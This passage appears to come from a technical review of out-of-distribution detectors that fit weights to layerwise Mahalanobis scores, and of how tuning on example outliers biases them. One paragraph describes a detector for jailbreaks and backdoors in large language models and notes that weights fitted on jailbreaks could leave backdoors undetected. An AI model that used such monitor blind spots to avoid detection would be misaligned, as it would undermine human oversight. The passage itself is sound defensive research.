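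For each pairing of a training set with an outlier set, Lee and colleagues fitted the weights on 1,000 in-distribution images and 1,000 outliers. They used nested cross-validation, which chooses settings on some parts of the data and checks them on others. They used the same 2,000 images to choose the size of the noise from eleven values between 0 and 0.2. The tuned detector beat ODIN in all 18 pairings, detecting between 82.5% and 100% of outliers at a 5% false alarm rate.

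Their scores are negative distances, and their positive group is the in-distribution pictures. Switching both conventions reverses the sign twice, so the weights stay the same. With distances $s_\ell$, the fitted model is

$$P(\text{outlier} \mid s) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-b-\sum_\ell w_\ell s_\ell\right)}$$

A positive weight $w_\ell$ means that a large distance at that block is evidence of an outlier. The constant $b$ depends on the share of outliers among the examples, which is one half here but usually far smaller in practice. A probability cut-off of 0.5 therefore doesn't give a known false alarm rate, and the developer still needs calibration data to set the threshold.

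### What the weights mean

There is an exact formula for the weights in one simple case. Suppose the layer scores of both groups are Gaussian, with means $m_{\text{in}}$ and $m_{\text{out}}$ and the same covariance matrix $C$. The logarithm of each group's density contains the same quadratic term in $s$, so the term cancels when one is subtracted from the other. What remains is a weighted sum plus a constant, with weights

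$$w = C^{-1}\left(m_{\text{out}} - m_{\text{in}}\right)$$

If the layers are independent, each weight is the layer's difference in means divided by its variance. Layers that separate the example outliers well get large weights, and the division corrects for differences in scale. Correlation between layers changes the weights. For example, if two layers have z-scores and the example outliers average 2 at the first layer and 1 at the second, the weights are 2 and 1 when the layers are independent, but 3.3 and −1.7 when their correlation is 0.8.

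The second weight is negative even though these outliers score higher than ordinary inputs at the second layer. Ordinary inputs that score high at the first layer usually score high at the second too, so subtracting part of the second score removes the variation the two layers share and makes the outliers' excess at the first layer easier to see.

The table gives the detection rate at 5% false alarms for several ways of weighting these two correlated layers. The last two rows add a constant to each layer's variance in the formula to imitate regularisation (a penalty on large weights).

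| Rule | Ratio of weights | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| First layer alone | 1 : 0 | 64% |
| Plain sum | 1 : 1 | 47% |
| Fitted, no penalty | 2 : −1 | 72% |
| Fitted, moderate penalty | 8 : 1 | 61% |
| Fitted, very strong penalty | 2 : 1 | 54% |

Logistic regression splits weight among redundant layers. Suppose three layers each separate the groups by 1.5, the first two have a correlation of 0.9, and the third is independent of both. The weights are then 0.8, 0.8 and 1.5, so the first two layers together get little more weight than the third alone. A plain sum would count the evidence they share twice.

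The size of a layer's weight is a poor guide to how well the layer detects outliers on its own. Lee and colleagues write that layers with ineffective scores would get weights close to zero, which is right for uncorrelated layers. But if the outliers in the two-layer example averaged 2 at the first layer and 0 at the second, the weights would be 5.6 and −4.4. The second layer's scores can't separate the groups by themselves, yet including them raises the detection rate from 64% to 95%.

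Negative weights also make the detector miss some anomalies. With weights of 3.3 and −1.7, an input that scores 0 at the first layer and 4 at the second gets a total of −6.7, which is lower than the total for almost any ordinary input. The joint Mahalanobis distance, fitted only to ordinary data, is 44 for the same input, above the threshold of 6.0, so it flags the input.

Real layer scores don't fit the Gaussian case well. Distances usually vary more for outliers than for ordinary inputs, so the covariances differ and the best rule contains squares and products of the scores. Logistic regression can only approximate this rule with a linear one. If a layer's outlier scores fall both far above and far below the ordinary average, so that outliers and ordinary inputs have the same average, the regression can give that layer a weight near zero and lose its signal.

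### Sample size and regularisation

Two thousand examples are plenty for the handful of weights in Lee and colleagues' detector, but the estimates get worse quickly with fewer examples or more similar layers. Cutting the examples from 1,000 to 20 per group makes the typical error in each weight about 7 times larger. Raising the correlation between two layers' scores from 0 to 0.99 has roughly the same effect, because the regression then has only small differences between the scores from which to estimate the separate weights. The errors in these two weights tend to have opposite signs, so they barely change the combined score when the layers agree but can change it a lot when the layers disagree.

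A different problem appears when some weighted sum separates the examples perfectly. The regression can then always improve its fit by scaling up the weights, so it has no finite solution. This could realistically happen, since several of Lee and colleagues' pairings had detection rates of 99.9% or 100%.

Regularisation solves the second problem and reduces the first. As the table shows, it also moves the weights away from the values given by the formula. Under a very strong penalty, they become proportional to the differences in means, which removes the negative weights and the discount for redundancy. If there were enough outliers to estimate the weights well, this lowers detection of the outliers used for fitting. With few examples, it can raise detection, because the unpenalised weights would be mostly noise.

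The penalty also makes the scale of the scores matter. In an unpenalised regression, multiplying a layer's scores by 10 divides its weight by 10 and changes nothing else. A penalty, however, shrinks the large weight that a layer with small scores needs, so developers should convert each layer's scores to z-scores before fitting.

Principal component analysis is another way to stabilise the fit. *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models* (Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues, 2025) fits a linear regression to the Mahalanobis distances from a language model's layers. Strongly correlated inputs make linear models overfit, so the paper first reduces the distances to their top 10 principal components.

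The discarded combinations may be informative. In the two-layer example, the sum varies most on ordinary data and the difference varies least. Keeping only the sum lowers detection from 72% to 47%. Ten components retain far more than one, but the method still favours directions in which scores vary a lot over directions in which the groups differ.

### How much of the gain comes from combining layers

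Lee and colleagues tested their two additions, the input noise and the extra layers, separately. They used a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with images of house numbers as the outliers.

| Layers | Input noise | Detection rate at 5% false alarms | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last only | No | 54.5% | 93.9% |
| Last only | Yes | 92.3% | 98.3% |
| All blocks | No | 91.5% | 98.4% |
| All blocks | Yes | 96.4% | 99.1% |

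Each addition adds about 37 points on its own. Once the noise is in place, the extra layers add only 4 points, which still cuts the share of missed outliers from 7.7% to 3.6%. The noise and the layers evidently fix mostly the same failures, at least for house numbers.

The comparison doesn't show whether the gain comes from combining layers. Going from the last layer to all blocks gives the detector scores from more of the network, but it also adds weights fitted to house numbers. The comparison includes neither an unweighted sum of scaled scores nor the best single block, either of which would have separated these effects.

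The best single block could have been a strong baseline. On a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, with TinyImageNet pictures as outliers, Zisselman and Tamar measured an AUROC of 97.0% for the Mahalanobis distance at the first layer alone and 98.2% for the full detector with fitted weights. The first layer may have done so well because shrinking the TinyImageNet pictures left traces in them. The regression was still useful for finding that layer without a separate search, but it needed the outliers to do so.

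### Before Lee and colleagues: local intrinsic dimensionality

Lee and colleagues took the regression from work on adversarial inputs. Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, in turn followed earlier detectors that fitted a logistic regression to estimates of how densely training data surround an input. Their own layer score measures how fast the number of neighbours grows with distance. On a flat sheet, doubling the radius quadruples the number of neighbours, while in a solid volume it multiplies the number by eight. The estimate for an input with $k$ nearest neighbours at distances $r_1 \le \dots \le r_k$ is

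$$\mathrm{LID}(x) = -\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ln\frac{r_i}{r_k}\right)^{-1}$$

The more dimensions the data fill, the more neighbours lie near the outer edge, so the ratios approach 1 and the estimate grows. Ma and colleagues argue that an attack can move a picture in any direction, including those in which natural pictures hardly vary, so altered pictures should have higher estimates.

One detector computes an anomaly score at every operation in the network, 26 for its CIFAR-10 classifier, and combines the scores with a logistic regression. The negative training examples included images with random noise as well as normal ones, so that the detector wouldn't learn to flag harmless noise. Against the Carlini–Wagner attack on CIFAR-10, its AUROC was 98.9%, compared with 93.8% for a regression on density and model uncertainty.

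Ma and colleagues also fitted the detectors on the simplest attack, which changes every pixel once by a small step, and tested them on harder ones. Their detector still reached an AUROC of 93.3% on Carlini–Wagner, a loss of under 6 points. A regression on model uncertainty alone reached only 2.7% on an attack that repeats the small step 50 times. Ma and colleagues suggest that the repeated steps push a picture so far past the decision boundary that the network is more certain about it than about normal pictures. The weight learned from the simple attack then had the wrong sign.

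### Better layer scores and other classifiers

Zisselman and Tamar kept Lee and colleagues' regression and set-up but replaced the Gaussian model of each layer with a normalising flow, a reversible function that reshapes a complicated distribution into a Gaussian one. The flow starts as a linear function, which is equivalent to fitting a Gaussian, and ten non-linear blocks then learn how the activations differ from a Gaussian.

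With weights fitted on real outliers, the average detection rate over nine pairings on ResNets rose from 96.0% to 97.4%. The largest gain, from 83.6% to 96.3%, was on a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100 with LSUN scenes as outliers. But Lee and colleagues had reported 91.4% for their own detector on that pairing, so more than half of the gain came from the baseline scoring lower than they had reported.

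The same regression can combine several kinds of score. In *Unity is strength*, Craighero, Angaroni and colleagues (2021) used it to combine the Mahalanobis distance, the local dimensionality and a one-class SVM score, each computed at four points in a DenseNet, for 12 inputs in all. The full set had the highest AUROC in 22 of 24 combinations of network, dataset and adversarial attack, counting one tie.

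That result holds when the regression is fitted on the same attack it is tested on. Craighero and colleagues then fitted everything on the one-step attack and tested on three others. By their reported AUROCs, the combination was best in only 7 of 18 cases, and the one-class SVM alone was best in 9. In the worst case, on a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, the combination's AUROC fell from 99.5% to 60.3%, while the Mahalanobis detector still reached 98.1%. This was presumably because the combination relied too heavily on the local dimensionality detector, which had dropped to 31.5%. Craighero and colleagues acknowledge that choosing weights for unknown attacks may be infeasible, and they suggest averaging, voting or statistical tests instead.

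*COOD* (Hogeweg, Gangireddy and colleagues, 2024) replaces the regression with a random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote. Each tree applies a series of tests, such as whether a score is above 0.7. A forest can therefore learn to flag an input when either of two scores is extreme, which no weighted sum can express exactly. It is also insensitive to the scale of the scores. However, it extrapolates poorly, because an input far more extreme than every training example ends up in the same branch as the most extreme one.

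COOD combines 19 measures for models that identify species from photographs. The measures come from the network's final features, its output and the input's nearest neighbours, so COOD combines different measures but not different layers. On a model for 8,142 species, it raised detection of ImageNet pictures without organisms from 54.3% to 83.3% at a false alarm rate of 1%. The outliers for training and testing came from the same collection. The most useful measures differed between models. Distances to neighbours, weighted by how mixed the neighbours' classes were, mattered most for a model that sorts pictures into eight broad groups, and a softened version of the top probability mattered most for the two models that distinguish individual species.

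Supervision also let Hogeweg and colleagues train the detector to reject ordinary pictures that the species model gets wrong, as well as outliers. On the eight-group model, it rejected 22.1% of the confident and badly wrong answers, while using the top probability instead rejected none.

### Language models

Vazhentsev and colleagues use the regression for a different purpose, predicting the quality of a language model's answer. At each layer, they compute the Mahalanobis distance of every token the model generates and average the distances over the answer. The regression predicts a quality score from these averages. They fit the means and covariances on one part of the training data and the regression on another, which avoids the mismatch between distances on training data and on new data. They then re-estimate the means and covariances on all the training data, which could shift the distances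 slightly from those used to fit the regression. Across eleven datasets, they report substantial improvements over existing ways of estimating a model's uncertainty.

A supervised regression can also detect anomalies when a distance tends to score them lower than normal inputs. Saghir (2026), in *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, describes each text by nine numbers that summarise how a small language model's activations change from layer to layer. On hateful and ordinary tweets, the Mahalanobis distance from ordinary texts had an AUROC of 44.4%, so hateful tweets tended to get lower scores. A logistic regression on the same nine numbers reached 64.4%. Saghir compared texts of similar length, because length alone can make a detector look good.

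The distance failed because the hateful tweets formed a tight cluster. Their centre was further from the reference than that of the ordinary tweets, but the ordinary tweets were so scattered that many were further away still. The regression could use the direction of the shift, which a distance ignores. This advantage didn't clearly carry over to comments from another source, where the regression's AUROC was 55.5%, with an uncertainty range of 49.7% to 58.2%, which includes chance.

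*Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a detector that combines all the layers into one Mahalanobis score without fitting layer weights. Different threats appeared at different depths, with jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training) standing out in early layers, plainly harmful requests in middle layers, and backdoors (hidden triggers planted during training) in late layers. A regression fitted on jailbreaks would put most of its weight on the early layers, and nothing in its training data would lead it to keep the late ones, where a backdoor would show.

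## How weights tuned on example outliers overstate performance

Critics argue that layer weights fitted on example outliers suit the kind of shift in those examples and may do badly on other kinds. They add that published results won't show this problem if the test outliers come from the same source as the examples.

### Fitting the three-layer detector on blur

Suppose a developer fits the weights on thousands of blurred pictures like input A, whose z-scores are 3.0, 1.2 and 0.2. Assume that the layers are independent, and that blurred pictures scatter around A's scores just as ordinary pictures scatter around zero. The formula for Gaussian scores then gives weights proportional to A's own z-scores. Dividing the weighted sum by its standard deviation on ordinary inputs gives

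$$S(x) = \frac{3.0\,z_1 + 1.2\,z_2 + 0.2\,z_3}{\sqrt{3.0^2 + 1.2^2 + 0.2^2}}$$

and a threshold of 1.64 gives 5% false alarms. Input A scores 3.24, so the detector flags it. Input B, the sharp picture of an unseen class with z-scores of 0.2, 0.8 and 2.8, scores 0.65 and passes. The last layer would catch B by itself, but here it has only a fifteenth of the early layer's weight.

The same assumptions give detection rates for whole groups of outliers that scatter around A or B.

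| Weights | Blurred pictures (like A) | Unseen classes (like B) |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted on blurred pictures | 94% | 16% |
| Fitted on unseen classes | 18% | 90% |
| Equal | 81% | 71% |

If the developer holds out some blurred pictures for a final test, the fitted weights catch 94% of them and equal weights catch 81%. The published gain would be 13 points, but the test would not show that detection of unseen classes had dropped from 71% to 16%.

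The usual safeguards against overfitting don't help. Every cross-validation fold would contain blurred pictures, and collecting more of them wouldn't change the weights, which are already the best possible for blur.

### Who made the criticism

In *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, published the same year as Lee and colleagues' detector, Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018) argued that learning to separate ordinary data from one outlier set gives no protection against outliers unlike that set. They tested this by fitting each detector on one outlier set and measuring its accuracy on a different one. They ran more than 10,000 experiments using seven image collections, plus random noise as extra outliers.

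Tuning and testing on the same outlier set, as is usual, gave more optimistic results than using different sets. On larger and more realistic images, the accuracy of the tested methods fell quickly towards 50%, the level of guessing.

That evidence bears on layer weights only indirectly, because none of the methods Shafaei and colleagues list fits weights to scores from several layers. Their methods include a binary classifier trained directly on ordinary and outlier pictures, and others that fit a support vector machine to the network's outputs or to neighbour distances. A classifier trained on whole pictures can fit the quirks of one outlier set far more easily than a regression on a handful of scores can. They also set each method's threshold using the example outliers. A layer-based detector that takes its threshold from calibration data would avoid that part of the performance loss.

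In *Generalized ODIN*, Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2020) applied the criticism to layer weights. They pointed out that the Mahalanobis detector's weights and input noise size were chosen separately for each outlier set. The 18 published results therefore come from 18 differently tuned detectors, and a developer who deploys one of them has no reason to expect the other 17 results. Hsu and colleagues added that the space of possible outliers is usually too large for any sample to cover, so the choice of sample biases the detector.

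Later papers treat the need for outliers as a limitation of the method. *Why Should we Combine Training and Post-Training Methods for Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (2019) notes that the method needs samples from the test outliers to tune its parameters. It was the only method compared in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) that needed a validation set containing outliers.

Haroush and colleagues give the theoretical reason why tuning involves a trade-off. Without knowing what the outliers look like, nobody can construct a test that is the most sensitive to all of them. Every reasonable detector is the best choice for some kind of outlier, so fitting weights on examples amounts to picking that kind in advance.

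### What the Mahalanobis detector lost without the test outliers

Lee and colleagues expected part of this objection. They acknowledged that a developer might have no outliers for validation, and repeated every experiment using ordinary pictures altered with FGSM instead. This attack changes every pixel by one small step in the direction that increases the classifier's error. The regression then learned to separate ordinary pictures from attacked ones. The table gives detection rates at a 5% false alarm rate for both ways of tuning.

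| Training set | Outliers | DenseNet, tuned on the test source | DenseNet, tuned on FGSM | ResNet, tuned on the test source | ResNet, tuned on FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 90.8% | 89.6% | 96.4% | 75.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 95.0% | 94.9% | 97.1% | 95.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 97.2% | 97.2% | 98.9% | 98.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 82.5% | 62.2% | 91.9% | 41.9% |
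| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | 86.6% | 87.2% | 90.9% | 70.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 91.4% | 91.4% | 90.9% | 56.6% |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 96.8% | 97.5% | 98.4% | 94.1% |
| House numbers | TinyImageNet | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| House numbers | LSUN | 100% | 100% | 99.9% | 99.9% |

The average fell from 94.7% to about 86%, and nearly all of the drop came from five of the 18 pairings, which lost more than 20 points each. Three of those five involve the ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, whose detection of house numbers fell from 91.9% to 41.9%. In 12 other pairings, the detector lost less than two points or did slightly better.

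Some of the small losses are weak evidence about the weights, because with networks trained on house numbers, nearly any sensible setting catches almost every outlier. FGSM tuning may also work unusually well on the shrunken TinyImageNet and LSUN pictures, because weights fitted to pixel-level noise could suit any traces of the shrinking. That is a guess, but it would explain why all four networks trained on CIFAR pictures had their largest losses on house numbers, which this benchmark didn't shrink from large photographs.

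Lee and colleagues concluded that their Mahalanobis detector, tuned without outliers, beats ODIN even when ODIN is tuned with them. Their results support this in 15 of the 18 pairings, and the three exceptions all have house numbers as the outliers. With the ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, ODIN tuned on house numbers caught 62.7% of them, about 21 percentage points more than the Mahalanobis detector tuned on FGSM.

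### Weights are not the only cause

The two ways of tuning differ in input noise as well as weights, because Lee and colleagues also chose the noise size on the validation outliers. ODIN shows how much a noise setting can matter. It has no layer weights, only a noise size and a temperature that softens the output probabilities. When the tuning data changed from house numbers to FGSM pictures, its detection of house numbers on the ResNet trained on CIFAR-100 fell from 62.7% to 12.2%. The classifier's top probability, which needs no tuning, detected 20.3%.

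*No True State-of-the-Art?* (2021) found the same sensitivity in ODIN. With CIFAR-100 as the ordinary data and house numbers as outliers, the noise size that worked best with the full data did badly with a small amount, and vice versa. A poorly chosen noise size can make ODIN perform worse than using the top probability as the score.

In the earlier comparison, leaving out either the noise or the extra layers lowered the Mahalanobis detector's detection of house numbers by less than 5 points on the ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. Tuning the full detector on FGSM pictures lowered it by more than 20 points, so badly chosen settings did more harm than leaving out either addition. The results don't show whether the weights, the noise setting, or both caused the larger drop.

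Haroush and colleagues suspect that the results on CIFAR-100 are also weak because the dataset has too few pictures for the method to estimate and invert its large covariance matrices. Poor covariance estimates can't by themselves explain a 50-point gap between two tunings of one detector, because both columns of the table use the same means and covariances, computed from the same training pictures. The ResNet tuned on the test source still caught about 91% of each outlier set. Poor estimates may make some layers unreliable, and a regression fitted to the right outliers can then work around those layers.

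A better layer score seems to reduce the dependence on tuning but not remove it. On the nine ResNet pairings, FGSM tuning lowered the Mahalanobis detector's average from 96.0% to 81.3%. Zisselman and Tamar's normalising-flow detector averaged 97.4% when tuned on real outliers, but 89.6% when tuned on adversarial pictures in the comparison by Haroush and colleagues. Its worst result across both networks was 48.9%, while the Gram detector, which fits no weights on outliers, never fell below 80.4%.

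### Weights on a kind of shift they were not fitted to

The test outliers in the table are all pictures with new content. Hebbalaguppe, Ghosal and colleagues (2022) also tested a change of style in *A Novel Data Augmentation Technique for Out-of-Distribution Sample Detection using Compounded Corruptions*. They tuned the Mahalanobis detector's regression and noise on FGSM pictures, using a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100. Their outliers were paintings, drawings and other renditions of objects from ImageNet-R, shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels.

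| Detector | Detection rate at 5% false alarms | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, tuned on FGSM | 14.0% | 56.2% |
| Top probability | 24.4% | 80.1% |
| Gram | 35.0% | 81.5% |
| ODIN | 46.0% | 88.6% |

The same tuned detector caught an average of 68.3% of more familiar outliers (house numbers, iSUN, and versions of TinyImageNet and LSUN). On the renditions, it did worse than the top probability, and its AUROC was close to chance.

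This is the closest we have to a direct test of fitted weights on an unfamiliar kind of shift. The result looks bad for them, but the test is imperfect. Hebbalaguppe and colleagues don't report a version fitted on renditions, so we can't rule out that the Mahalanobis distance itself is a poor score for this kind of picture. ImageNet-R also uses ImageNet's classes, which only partly match those of CIFAR-100, so the content changes along with the style.

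Weights transfer much better between similar shifts. Lee and colleagues fitted the regression on FGSM attacks and tested it on three other attacks, for two network designs and three training sets. In 15 of 18 cases, the AUROC was within 3.5 points of that of a regression fitted on the attack being tested. The three exceptions were all on ResNets, and the worst was DeepFool on the network for house numbers, where the AUROC fell from 95.7% to 72.2%. All of these attacks make small, deliberate changes to pixels, so they are more alike than blur and an unseen class are.

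The original ODIN paper, *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), contains the best evidence in defence of tuning on example outliers. For a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, it tuned ODIN's two settings on six outlier sets in turn and tested each version on three outlier sets. The error rates were quite similar whichever set it used for tuning.

This is compatible with Lee and colleagues' finding that, on the same network design and training set, FGSM tuning lowered ODIN's performance by 3 to 16 points. Real outlier sets may be similar enough for settings to carry over between them, while adversarial images are a different kind of input. ODIN also has no equivalent of the layer weights, which can remove a whole layer from the decision.

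*Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) reports results separately for data that the tuning did not cover. On that data, combining ODIN with a Mahalanobis score that ignores the classes still improved detection in most cases. Fitted combinations therefore don't always fail on new outliers, but a developer can't tell from the published figure whether a given one will.

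### The choice of tuning set can change which detector wins

In *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026) tuned each of several leading detectors on different outlier sets from OpenOOD, a standard benchmark. The share of missed outliers varied so much with the tuning set that the ranking of the detectors could change. Researchers could in principle make their method rank first by tuning every method on a set that favors their own, without using any test images.

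They then asked how to tune without any outliers. One answer was pictures made of random noise, and another was FGSM pictures. Their own proposal was to use classes from the training data:

1. Remove some classes at random and train a new copy of the network on the rest.
2. Treat pictures from the removed classes as outliers and the others as ordinary.
3. Repeat with other random choices, and pick the settings with the best average AUROC over all the copies.
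4. Choose how many classes to remove by scoring the settings again on fresh samples, then apply the best ones to the original network.

For CIFAR-10, they removed between one and five classes, with ten random choices for each number, which meant training 50 extra networks.

They compared the three sources of tuning data on five detectors. KNN measures the distance to the $k$-th nearest training example, and its only setting is $k$. The other four adjust activations before computing a score. ReAct's only setting is the cap it puts on high activations, and ASH's is the share of activations it removes. VRA has three settings and PLF has seven. The table gives the AUROC for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, averaged over six outlier sets.

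| Detector | Settings | Tuned on noise pictures | Tuned on FGSM | Tuned on removed classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KNN | 1 | 81.5% | 81.5% | 81.6% |
| ASH | 1 | 79.1% | 79.2% | 79.0% |
| ReAct | 1 | 76.8% | 79.2% | 80.7% |
| VRA | 3 | 68.7% | 79.1% | 80.8% |
| PLF | 7 | 67.6% | 80.1% | 80.9% |

The detectors with more settings depended more on the tuning data. VRA and PLF scored 12 to 13 points lower when tuned on noise images than when tuned on removed classes, while KNN and ASH scored about the same either way. Tuning on removed classes beat tuning on FGSM examples by only one or two points here, but by about 7 points for PLF on a network for 200 ImageNet classes (87.1% against 80.3%).

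The number of settings is only a rough guide, since ReAct has one setting and still lost 4 points with noise pictures. The extra flexibility also helped little, since PLF has seven settings and still did worse than KNN in this table, even with the best of the three tunings.

Some of the paper's claims are stronger than its results support. Mondal and colleagues write that their method was best for PLF on all five outlier sets with a ResNet for the full ImageNet, but their results show it best on three.

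All five detectors work on a single layer, so applying their results to layer weights is an inference, though it seems a reasonable one. The Mahalanobis detector has a few layer weights and a noise size, about as many settings as VRA or PLF, and a regression over every layer of a deep network has many more. Layer weights have one advantage, because a poor weight leaves the other layers' scores intact, while a poor value for one of PLF's settings distorts its only score. This advantage disappears when the regression puts nearly all its weight on one layer.

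### Adversarial and noise pictures as stand-ins

FGSM images remain a common substitute for real outliers, and a developer can make any number of them from ordinary data. The version of the Mahalanobis detector in *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) still gets its layer weights from a regression on them. In the tables, the harm from this substitution ranges from slight to severe.

The first difficulty is that the attack also has a setting, the size of the change to each pixel. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* uses 0.001, while Hebbalaguppe and colleagues use 0.05, a 50-fold difference that is large even if the papers scale their pixels differently. A tiny change produces pictures that hardly differ from ordinary ones at most layers, so the regression has little to learn from. A large change produces visible noise, and the regression will favour whichever layers respond to it. Mondal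 and colleagues tried three sizes each for the attack and for random noise, and found that the results varied significantly with the noise level. They say earlier papers presumably chose the level by hand.

The second difficulty is that small attacks stay close to the original picture. Hebbalaguppe and colleagues argue that results on such substitutes are a poor guide to natural outliers, whose pixel values lie much further from the training data. Random noise has the opposite problem because it is so unlike any photograph that many sets of weights detect it perfectly. Regression on the tuning data then cannot identify which of them would work on photographs.

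FGSM images could still serve as a rough check. If weights tuned on them differ greatly from weights tuned on real outliers, the choice of examples matters. Similar weights are weaker evidence that the choice doesn't matter, because both sets might give too little weight to the same layer.

### Removing classes from the training data

Pictures from removed classes are real photographs taken with the right camera in the right setting. They are also close to the training data, and Mondal and colleagues expect a detector that can separate such hard cases to handle easier ones too.

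The three-layer example gives a reason for doubt. Removed classes differ in content, like input B, so weights fitted on them would catch 90% of unseen classes but only 18% of blurred pictures. Blurred pictures show up at a different layer, so they aren't just a harder or easier version of the same problem.

The ImageNet results show a hint of this. Mondal and colleagues compared their tuning on removed classes with the benchmark's tuning on real outliers, using networks for 200 and for 1,000 ImageNet classes. Tuning on removed classes did slightly better on near outliers in eight of ten comparisons. On far outliers it did worse in all ten, by 0.3 to 3.4 points, with the largest losses for PLF and VRA. The CIFAR networks didn't show the same pattern.

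Part of the far-outlier gap may come from the benchmark. It tunes the ImageNet detectors on pictures from OpenImage-O, and a separate subset of the same collection is one of the three far-outlier test sets. Critics objected in 2018 to tuning and testing on outliers from the same source.

Removing classes also requires retraining copies of the network, which Mondal and colleagues say was manageable for image classifiers of this size but would take a lot of computing for large language models. Fitting layer weights this way is harder still, because each retrained copy has its own scale of scores at every layer. The developer would have to convert each copy's scores to z-scores before fitting, or the weights wouldn't carry over to the original network.

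### Mixing several kinds of outlier

A developer can also collect outliers of many kinds and fit one set of weights to all of them. In the three-layer example, an equal mixture of blurred pictures and unseen classes has average z-scores of 1.6, 1.0 and 1.5. Weights in those proportions are a fair approximation, though the simple formula doesn't hold exactly because the mixture forms two clusters. These weights catch 83% of blurred pictures and 71% of unseen classes.

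That fixes the failure but removes nearly all the benefit of fitting, because equal weights catch 81% and 71%. As the mixture gets broader, the average outlier looks moderately unusual at every layer, and the fitted weights become closer to equal.

Tuning weights on a mixture of outliers doesn't protect against kinds of shift that the mixture leaves out. For example, an input with z-scores of 0, 3 and 0 stands out only at the middle layer. With the mixture's weights it scores 1.24, below the threshold of 1.64, so the detector misses it. Equal weights catch it, because the plain sum is 3.0, above its threshold of 2.85. The fitted weights rank the middle layer lowest because it wasn't needed to detect blur or unseen classes.

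Lee and colleagues fitted weights on one outlier source at a time, so their results don't show how well weights fitted on a mixture would work. A direct test would fit weights on several kinds of shift and measure detection on a kind left out of the mixture. There is little evidence of this sort for layer weights.

### Settings from ordinary data alone

Some researchers avoid this problem by not fitting weights. Hsu and colleagues gave every layer the same weight when they used the Mahalanobis detector as a baseline. *Natural Attribute-based Shift Detection* (2021) did the same, and also tried the layer before the output by itself, because earlier work had found that validating on outliers biases a detector towards those outliers.

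These baselines are weaker than they need to be because both add raw distances, so the widest layers dominate the sum. A detector with fitted weights would beat them partly by correcting the scale. Adding z-scores instead would give a fairer baseline.

The developer can also keep a regression's correction for correlated layers without using outliers. The Gaussian formula multiplies the inverse covariance matrix $C^{-1}$ by the difference in means, and only that difference requires outliers. If the developer assumes that outliers raise every layer's z-score equally, the weights become $C^{-1}$ times a list of ones. For the earlier example of two layers with a correlation of 0.9 and an independent third, this gives the same proportions as the regression. The assumption will be wrong for most outliers, but it isn't tuned to any particular kind of shift.

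The noise size can come from ordinary data too. Hsu and colleagues choose the value that brings ordinary validation pictures closest to the training data on average. In terms of distance, this is

$$\varepsilon^* = \arg\min_\varepsilon \sum_{x \in \text{calibration}} M(\hat{x}_\varepsilon)$$

where $\hat{x}_\varepsilon$ is the picture after noise of size $\varepsilon$. They search only six values and halve the result if it overshoots. The rule ignores how far outliers move, and relies on ODIN's observation that ordinary pictures tend to move further. They report that it improved or maintained performance for each of the scores they tried, including the Mahalanobis distance.

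### When the developer knows the shift

Sometimes the likely outliers are known in advance. *A Benchmark of Medical Out of Distribution Detection* (2020) distinguishes three situations: pictures unrelated to medicine, scans taken incorrectly, and scans of diseases absent from the training data. A hospital can easily collect incorrectly taken scans, such as side views of the chest sent to a model that expects front views. The benchmark tunes detectors on some outlier datasets within each situation and tests them on others, so it measures how well tuning transfers between datasets with the same general kind of shift.

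Fitted weights are the right choice in a case like this, and the gain is real. A developer who expects only blurred pictures should take the detector that catches 94% of them over the one that catches 81%. Haroush and colleagues agree that knowledge of the outliers is useful when available, and suggest using it to choose which layers and channels to monitor. For general use, they recommend keeping a set of specialised detectors and updating it as new kinds of outlier appear.

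A specialised detector can run beside a general one with little loss in performance. If the blur-fitted weights and the equal weights each have a false alarm rate of 2.5%, both thresholds rise to 1.96 and the total false alarm rate stays at or below 5%. The pair then detects at least 90% of blurred pictures and at least 59% of pictures from unseen classes, compared with 94% and 16% for the blur-fitted weights alone.

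Each detector added to the set raises the threshold for all of them, so each one catches fewer outliers. If ten detectors share a 5% false-alarm rate equally, each has a threshold of 2.58, and the blur detector catches only 75% of blurred pictures, while a single detector with equal weights catches 81%. Specialised weights are therefore worth using for a few shifts that the developer has good reason to expect.

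## Choosing which layers to include, and mixing features before scoring

Leaving a layer out of a sum is the same as giving it a weight of zero. A developer who weights every layer equally avoids choosing which ones to leave out, but the detector detects outliers less well, because each layer adds its own random variation to the total whether or not it responds to the outlier.

### What an extra layer costs

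Suppose a group of outliers raises the z-scores of three independent layers by 1.5 each, looks ordinary at every other layer, and varies as much as ordinary inputs do. The sum of those three layers catches 83% of the group at a 5% false alarm rate. Adding three layers that don't respond lowers this to 58%, and adding nine instead lowers it to 36%, because the outliers' average total stays 4.5 above normal while the standard deviation of the total grows from 1.7 to 2.4 and 3.5, respectively.

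A layer can be worth adding even if it responds more weakly than the others. If the layers are independent, an extra one improves a plain sum as long as outliers shift its score by at least a little under half the average shift at the layers already included. In this example, the fourth layer would need a shift of at least 0.70.

Near-duplicate layers can also make a detector miss outliers that affect only other layers. Suppose a detector uses five late layers whose scores have pairwise correlations of 0.9, plus one early layer whose score is independent of theirs. The sum of all six scores has a 15% chance of catching an outlier that raises only the early layer's score by 3. Dropping four of the late layers raises the chance to 68%. Developers can find such duplicates with calibration data alone, since the correlations are computed on ordinary inputs.

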